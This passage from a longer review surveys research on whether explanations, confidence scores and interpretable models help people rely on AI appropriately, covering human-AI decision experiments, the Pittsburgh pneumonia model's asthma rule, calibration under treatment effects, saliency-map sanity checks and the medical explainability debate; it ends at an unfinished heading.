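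Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give less attention to both explanations and confidence scores. Their comparison doesn't support that suggestion, because the experiments with confidence scores also differed from the others in their tasks, models and participants. An average effect near zero can also result from benefits in some tasks and harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few experiments to test whether, for instance, explanations work better with some types of AI.

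The relative skill of people and AI mattered far more. Where people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

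### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a more hopeful account of why so many explanations fail. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice about effort. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they have little reason to use it for checking.

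A simple formula, which is not theirs, makes the trade-off concrete. Let p be the probability that the model is right, b the extra value of a right answer over a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. Accepting the answer unchecked loses (1 − p)b on average, so checking is worthwhile only if

c < (1 − p)b

In the income task, b was 7 cents, because a right answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one lost 2. A check would have been worth at most 0.35 cents at 95% confidence and up to 3.15 cents at 55%. A confidence score helps people estimate how much a check is worth, and a good explanation makes checking easier. If this is correct, someone with both can save their checking for doubtful answers.

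Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, where doing the task alone took more effort, explanations reduced this overreliance. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more. These results are stronger evidence than an after-the-fact account of failed experiments, because the study deliberately varied the effort and rewards. But mazes are a favourable case for explanations, since tracing a proposed route is much easier than finding one.

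Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues more broadly that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. In the income task, for example, nobody can confirm from eight census attributes what a stranger earned, so Shapley values could not have settled a disagreement with the model.

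Fok also distinguishes two standards for appropriate reliance. The outcome standard is whether the person accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The strategy standard is whether the person followed the model when it was more likely to be right than they were. Someone who accepts a wrong answer that the model gave with 95% confidence fails by the first standard but does well by the second. A confidence score helps with strategy, but to get an individual outcome right, people need something that shows whether that particular answer is correct.

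### Evidence people can check

The theory fits several experiments from 2026. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced players in trivia tournaments. Teams first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 43% to 82%.

The confidence scores contributed little. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by confidence did barely better than chance, partly because the scores came from different systems and were not on the same scale. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team had already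 guessed nitrogen and kept that answer.

Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. In another round, one AI system supported a team's answer with 95% confidence, but the team switched to the other system's answer, which had 80% confidence, because its explanation cited the wording of the question. The new answer was correct. However, Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. When players changed an answer, they gave explanations as the reason in 4.4% of cases and confidence in 2.2%, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems.

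Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a controlled test that shows when a warning helps. Doshi-Velez had also co-written the 2017 paper that defended explanations as a remedy for incomplete goals. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI system which puzzle pieces to place. Most participants could not see the board and had to decide from the system's messages whether to accept each move.

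| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

Participants learned from the description which piece the system had picked but not why, so it was closer to evidence than to an explanation in the usual sense. They could compare it with the instruction, and they accepted fewer wrong moves without accepting fewer correct ones.

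For the third row, the researchers used the right answers to decide where to express doubt, which a real system could not do. The last row used an estimate the model could produce itself, but on these moves it was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Compared with the description alone, it lowered acceptance of correct moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. Poelitz and colleagues therefore found that communicating uncertainty could have a large benefit, but that this model's estimate was too poor to provide it. Participants judged recordings and might act differently in a live exchange.

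Uncertainty displays can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted. None of these groups was significantly more accurate than a group that saw no uncertainty information (62% to 65%, against 66%).

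But the displays did change behaviour. People who saw a score for each step clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web less. Highlighting individual words made people agree with the model more. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident, which may be one reason accuracy did not improve. A person who relies on a poor estimate instead of looking up the answer is worse informed than before.

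### When a written explanation beat probabilities

The largest recent gain from explanations came on LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. People who saw only the answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw the model's probability for each option scored 47.0%. People scored 72.5% with an explanation written by the model, well above the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer.

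The gain also appeared on questions the model got wrong, so persuasion alone cannot explain it. People shown the model's explanations answered 47.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 35.0% for people shown probabilities. Even with explanations, people got more than half of them wrong, and each group had only 20 people.

Everything needed to check an LSAT answer is on the page, so this result is consistent with Fok's theory. It fits less well with the argument about effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues had cited reading questions, including LSAT questions, from the study by Bansal and colleagues as a case in which an explanation takes about as much effort as the task. Cohen and colleagues also tested the short expert explanations from that study, and people scored 55.5% with them. The model's explanations may have set out more of the argument, helping readers find the faulty step.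 If so, whether an explanation contains something to check matters more than how much there is to read, but the experiment did not test this directly.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation, while their confidence rose only at the last step. A second experiment compared different kinds of help in separate groups of 20. People given written explanations corrected 16.2% of the model's mistakes and those given probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. People can also check a panel against the pattern in front of them, so being able to check an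 answer in principle is evidently not enough for explanations to help. The explanations may have failed here because words are a poor guide to a pattern of shapes.

Cohen and colleagues also estimated how well a rule would have done if it had used the probabilities in place of people's judgment. The rule accepted the model's answer when its top choice was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% those participants achieved when they saw the same probabilities. This is only an estimate, calculated afterwards from existing answers, but it suggests that some of the value of a confidence score is lost when people must decide how to act on it.

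## A pneumonia model that was accurate and unsafe to act on

In medicine, acting on a prediction often changes the outcome that the model predicted, whereas a participant's decision in the income task had no effect on what the stranger earned. The best-known example is the pneumonia model that Caruana cited in the 2017 debate. It came from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisited.

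### The project and its data

The project aimed to find as many pneumonia patients as possible who could safely recover at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record had 46 features, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

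The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They mainly measured the share of patients who died among those a model had predicted would survive. The eight models' results were within one percentage point of one another. Of the roughly 30% of patients the models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

One of the eight methods learned rules that a person could read, for example that anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60 was at high risk. The project's doctors wanted the death rate among patients it labelled low-risk to be no more than about 1%. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) reported in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that one version met this standard, since 15 of the 1,521 test patients it labelled low-risk died.

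According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On another pneumonia dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.77. On the dataset discussed here, the neural network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

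### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In his talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled that when the researchers showed the rule to doctors, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

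The 2015 paper presents this explanation as fact, but the talk describes it as the doctors' best guess. Neither gives figures for the care that patients with asthma received. The guess is plausible, and if it is even partly right, the rule was dangerous, because a hospital using the model might have sent these patients home.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they decided against using the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get prompt care and so appear to be at low risk. The project went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, in which the effect of asthma is a single visible number that anyone can change.

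### A sum of readable curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. β₀ is a starting score, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. A GAM lets these curves bend, whereas logistic regression requires straight lines. A doctor can read the contribution of age from one graph, whatever the patient's other features are. The researchers also added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, to capture those that matter in combination, and drew each as a heat map. One showed that, among patients with cancer, the youngest were at the highest risk.

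A death rate of about 10% corresponds to a starting score of −2.20. In this model, being 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the pairs are ignored and everything else contributes nothing, an 86-year-old with such a fever scores −2.20 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.85, a 30% risk of death. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated from the same records that asthma reduces the odds of death by 20%, a contribution of −0.22. If this patient also had asthma, the predicted risk would fall to 26%.

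The GAM with pairs was at least as accurate as the opaque models in the comparison. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

Its curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got faster and more aggressive care. Other curves revealed oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve, for example, had an unusual shape because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

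A doctor who distrusts a curve can redraw or remove it without changing the rest of the model. Deleting the asthma column from the data and retraining is less reliable, because the curves for related features, such as wheezing, can shift and take over part of asthma's effect.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built an editor for this purpose, described in *Interpretability, Then What?*, and used it on the same pneumonia model with a doctor on their team. They removed the effect of asthma, so the model gave patients with asthma an average risk, though their true risk without treatment may be higher. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to that of people about 30 years younger. The second edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients.

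### Why calibration cannot reveal the fault

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients with asthma, who received intensive care, and 1,000 patients with mild pneumonia and no asthma, who would have recovered just as well at home.

| | Patients with asthma | Mild cases without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate in the records | 5% | 5% |
| Risk predicted by the model | 5% | 5% |
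| Death rate if sent home | 15% | 5% |
| Extra deaths if all 1,000 go home | 100 | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall and within each group. A hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6% would expect 50 deaths among the patients with asthma, but 150 would die. The hospital could not tell from the scores which group it can safely send home.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs would not help, because the training data include many patients with asthma. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be low for the same reason. More records from the same hospitals would only reduce the estimated uncertainty around the 5%.

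In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) use notation that makes the gap explicit. If Y_t is the outcome a patient would have under treatment t, with 1 for death, then the records give

P(Y_hospital = 1 | asthma) = 5%

but the decision to send someone home also depends on

P(Y_home = 1 | asthma) = 15%.

Fixing the model makes it score worse on the usual test. If a doctor raises the predicted risk for patients with asthma to 15%, the model's calibration error for that group rises from zero to ten percentage points, because the test still uses records of patients in hospital. A developer who chose between the two versions by calibration would choose the original, dangerous version.

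The original model would eventually lose its calibration if the hospital used it, because 15% of the patients with asthma would die instead of 5%. But a good model can lose its calibration too, because if doctors give extra treatment to patients with a high predicted risk and the treatment works, fewer of them die than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that made no difference to outcomes.

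A model's AUC can also rise when acting on its predictions harms patients. In one example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will die soon. Radiotherapy helps these patients most, so without it they die even sooner, and the model's AUC goes up. In the pneumonia case, AUC would probably fall, since patients the model rated as low-risk would start dying. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

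### The reply that the question was wrong

Defenders of uncertainty estimates can answer that the model was well calibrated, but that the project needed an uncertainty estimate for a different quantity. The model correctly predicted how likely patients were to die under the usual care, and the project required an estimate of their risk without it. Caruana partly agrees. He says that the problem is in the data, and that the same predictions would suit an insurer setting aside money for patients who will get the usual care. A proper estimate of the risk at home would also have been very uncertain, because nobody in the data had been treated at home.

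The project's own papers support this reply. Ambrosino et al. and Cooper et al. both wrote that they were assuming patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. They could see this problem from how the data had been collected, without reading any model. Cooper et al. considered it unethical to choose at random which patients to send home. They suggested instead giving the model to randomly selected doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam et al. recommend a similar trial, and also recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment.

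But the asthma rule identified patients for whom the assumption fails, which a general warning does not do. A trial might have missed the harm to them. If 5% of the patients sent home had asthma and their death rate rose by ten percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only half a point, and benefits to other patients could hide that increase. The researchers would have to analyse asthma patients separately, which they would be more likely to do if they already suspected a problem. Even if they found the fault, they would do so only after patients had died, whereas members of the project found it by reading the rule and discussing it at a meeting.

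Causal analysis of existing records also requires someone to think of the ways in which patients with asthma were treated differently, and the records have to contain them. This problem is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness, because nobody had built into the model the fact that its predictions were for patients who might get no hospital care.

A simple table of death rates by illness might well have shown the asthma pattern and raised the same suspicion, without anyone reading a model. The doctors had to supply the reason for the rule, and a team without doctors might have mistaken the rule for a medical discovery. Reading the model was an easy way to find something worth investigating, but finding out how patients with asthma fare at home would still have required outcome data or a trial.

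### Whether experts find such faults, and what they do next

Lengerich and colleagues provide newer evidence that the problem is common. They fitted GAMs to three sets of intensive-care records spanning about three decades at one American hospital system. In all three, the risk of death rose with blood sodium but fell again above 150 milliequivalents per litre, so severe cases seemed safer than moderate ones. In the most recent records, patients above that level got more water and electrolyte replacement, so the treatment explanation is better supported here than in the asthma case.

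They also automated part of the search with statistical tests for sudden jumps and reversals in a curve. These tests are of little use for a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, where a person has to recognise that the effect is in the wrong direction.

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained a GAM on 15,589 intensive-care stays at a German hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected its curves and removed 18 they considered problematic. The final model still performed about as well as an opaque one (an AUC of 0.680 against 0.665), though neither was very accurate. Hegselmann and colleagues described the results of the inspection as mixed. The comparison doesn't show that the removed curves would have harmed anyone.

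Experts can spot an odd curve and misunderstand its cause. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a GAM that finds the tops of severe storm clouds in satellite images. The researchers noticed a spike in the score for dark areas and guessed that the model was using shadows, but they found a different cause when they looked at the images. Such a guess is easy to check against images, whereas the Pittsburgh doctors would have needed details of how each patient was treated to check theirs.

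Editing has spread beyond medicine. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), engineers change the curves of a model of ground movement to agree with what they know of the physics. Editing is risky when the experts are wrong or want something other than accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from zero to 3% of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five flattened the curve anyway, one so that more debt would never count in an applicant's favour, and the other to avoid penalising people with no debt.

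The researchers had suggested raising that part of the curve as one of the tasks, so the two might not have done it unprompted. The second had a reason that a lender could defend as policy. But if the pattern is real, the edited model will overestimate how many of these borrowers repay. A calibration check on borrowers with no debt would show this if the lender had lent to enough of them. But a calibration check would count just as strongly against the asthma edit, so someone still has to judge which of the two patterns should stay in the model.

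## Apartment prices and hospital diagnoses: explanations that did not expose errors

The Pittsburgh researchers showed the asthma rule to doctors and asked for their opinion of it. But most people who use a model are deciding what to do about a particular case, not inspecting the model for faults. Two large experiments tested whether such users catch a model's mistakes when they can see how it works or which parts of an image it responds to.

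### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. The participants had help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

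In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated prices for the same apartments and saw the same eight facts about each. Four groups were shown a model's predictions, and a fifth had no model. One version of the model used all eight facts and another used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, but their predictions were nearly identical. Some people could also see the number by which the model multiplied each fact it used. After ten practice apartments, people priced twelve more. For each of these, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

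The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice the model's mistakes. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the invented apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom.

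People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque eight-feature model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, they also made larger errors than people who could not, and people with no model did better than people with one. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

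In a third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the readable model disappeared. The researchers suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this on 800 more people by showing half of them a red warning beside the odd apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and should be taken into account. The warning moved people's estimates further from the model's bad predictions, and readability then made no significant difference.

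This is encouraging evidence for warning users about unfamiliar inputs rather than explaining the model to them. However, the researchers wrote the warning by hand, knowing which apartments were odd, whereas an automatic system would have to detect them. The warning also named the odd feature, which made it partly an explanation, and nobody tested a warning without that detail.

The researchers had found the traps by reading the model, since its coefficients made it obvious that it would overvalue bathrooms. A readable model helped people looking for its faults, as in the pneumonia project, but not people trying to price an apartment.

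### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparable test on clinicians in 2023, which Malcom and Smith describe for the university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the test, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

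Clinicians saw ratings from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), systematically biased ratings for three others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations, shown as highlights on the chest X-ray, and 231 did not.

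| What clinicians saw | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73% |
| Sound model, rating only | 76% |
| Sound model, rating and highlights | 77% |
| Biased model, rating only | 62% |
| Biased model, rating and highlights | 64% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Highlights recovered 2.3 of those points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Some highlights marked plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To spot the bias from such a highlight, a clinician had to realise that it marked bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model was therefore diagnosing pneumonia from age. Clinicians had little chance to notice such a pattern in three patients.

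A confidence score from the same model would not have warned them either, because the model rated pneumonia as likely in these patients. But a calibration check by age group could have exposed this fault before any clinician saw the model. Among patients over 80 whom the model rated as likely to have pneumonia, fewer would have had it than predicted. The same check would not have exposed the asthma fault, because those predictions matched the records.

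Smaller studies also give little reason to expect explanations to help clinicians much. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlights. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant.

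Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested a richer explanation on six radiologists. To explain its assessment of a lung nodule, their model showed features that radiologists use themselves, such as edge sharpness, along with example images. The full explanation made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This result is only suggestive with six people, but Bansal and colleagues saw the same tendency in a much larger experiment.

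### Withholding the wrong predictions

If explanations do not help clinicians reject a wrong prediction, hiding the prediction might work better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and similar patients. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so this tested something close to a perfect uncertainty estimate. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, with the correct ones making up about 11% of those hidden. Clinicians instead saw a message that the model deferred to them.

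The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction, nearly all of them ones the model got wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments was significant, though the difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had ticked a box beforehand to confirm that it did not mean this.

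Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had. Training might therefore solve much of the problem, although the experienced group also contained more physicians and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. Jabbour and colleagues note that developers usually evaluate deferral by simulation, assuming that people will decide as they would without a model. That assumption did not hold here, and a real uncertainty estimate would also have failed to flag some wrong predictions.

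### How image highlights work

Highlights like these often come from gradients. A classifier gives each possible diagnosis c a score S_c(x), where x is the list of pixel values in the image. The simplest highlight for pixel i is

Eᵢ(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The software computes this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, then colours the pixels with the largest values.

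A gradient can be zero even where a pixel matters. Suppose a score rises with the darkness x of a shadow until x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the shadow in this image has x = 2, making it slightly darker or lighter changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although the score is entirely due to the shadow. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, and averaging the gradients on the way to the real image:

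IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages ½. The shadow's attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole score.

Other variants are designed to produce clearer pictures. SmoothGrad averages the highlights of many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, and its highlights have crisp outlines. GradCAM computes its highlights from the network's last convolutional layer.

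### Highlights that ignore the model

A highlight on the right part of an image may have little to do with the model, even if it is crisp and convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing it had learned was left. If a highlight explains what the network learned, it should change. The second test shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess at new images, so its highlights should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

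Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, and in the first test their highlights hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. Some highlights also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

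The results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the relevant object for a trained network but not for a random one. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared, and passing is also weak evidence in its favor, since highlights can change with the model and still mislead people about it.

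### Searching for an unknown shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. For instance, a hospital's tag on an X-ray may predict a disease because that hospital treats the sickest patients. Developers often use highlights to look for shortcuts, and the published examples are usually successes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether highlights also work for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

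They planted shortcuts, such as a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. They then added the tag to images that the trained network had put in other classes. If the network moved more than 85% of these images to the pre-puberty class, they counted it as relying on the tag. They counted a network as normal if it moved fewer than 10% of images for each of the planted patterns.

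When the test images contained the tag, highlights usually marked it, even if the network was ignoring it. On a dog-breed task, the researchers scored how closely plain gradients matched an ideal highlight covering only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The score was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed a third kind of shortcut, a blurred background.

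To represent a user who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared the two networks' highlights on images without it. They concluded that the highlights would not reveal the tag. The results don't clearly support this, because the similarity for three of the four methods was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which the researchers themselves class as weak. However, a developer usually has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and gives a more optimistic view of whether some post-hoc explanations can detect unknown shortcuts.

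The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad highlights. The highlights made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Telling people about possible shortcuts did not lower the median for highlights. The median fell to 2 only for people using a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept that a person has to choose in advance.

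### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. In a complete method, the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline. In a linear method, if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

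Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for instance whether its output rises or falls. The user applies some rule to the attributions and gives an answer. Let the specificity be the rule's chance of being right about the least favourable model that behaves in the first way, and the sensitivity its chance for the least favourable model that behaves in the second. Then

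specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, and no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes being considered, and that the family of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size normally satisfy the second condition.

For example, suppose two models each have a single feature x, and one outputs x while the other outputs 3x − 2x². Both outputs are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires both attributions at x = 1 to be 1. But if x rises to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.88. The attribution describes the total change in output from the baseline, but the user wanted to know how the output would respond to a small change from the current value of x.

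The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that attributions are usually wrong, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on neural networks trained on real data. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at showing which way to change a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but not on images. The researchers recommend the more direct method of changing the feature and rerunning the model many times. This can show whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output, but only if someone thinks to test it.

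### Explanation or validation in medicine

Doctors and computer scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from failures like these. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, because users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues preferred thorough validation, including tests on data from other hospitals, and warned against making explanations compulsory.

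Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this criticism applies mainly to images. A highlight over a kidney doesn't show that the model has recognised a kidney. In a patient's record, each feature has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on body mass index and glucose can judge whether that makes sense. The apartment experiments count against this reply, because features such as bathrooms are easy to understand and participants still overlooked the problem. But the participants were not experts, and they saw a whole model instead of the reasons for one prediction.

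Cinà and colleagues have a stronger argument about developers. They say that explanation and validation can be used together, and that clinical trials are slow, expensive and imperfect. If an explanation shows that a model is medically implausible, its developers can discard it before a trial starts. Cinà and colleagues add that medical AI needs closer oversight than drugs do, partly because it can become unreliable when its inputs change. Uncertainty estimates are meant to help with that problem, but Cinà and co-authors reported in 2020 that these estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar patients in medical records.

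The practical disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues accept that validation is essential and that explanation methods may be too immature to be a hard requirement. According to Cinà's team, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying how a model works in general. The two groups still disagree about whether clinicians should see explanations for each patient. For image highlights, the experiments so far favour Ghassemi and colleagues' position.

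### Whether outside data would have been enough

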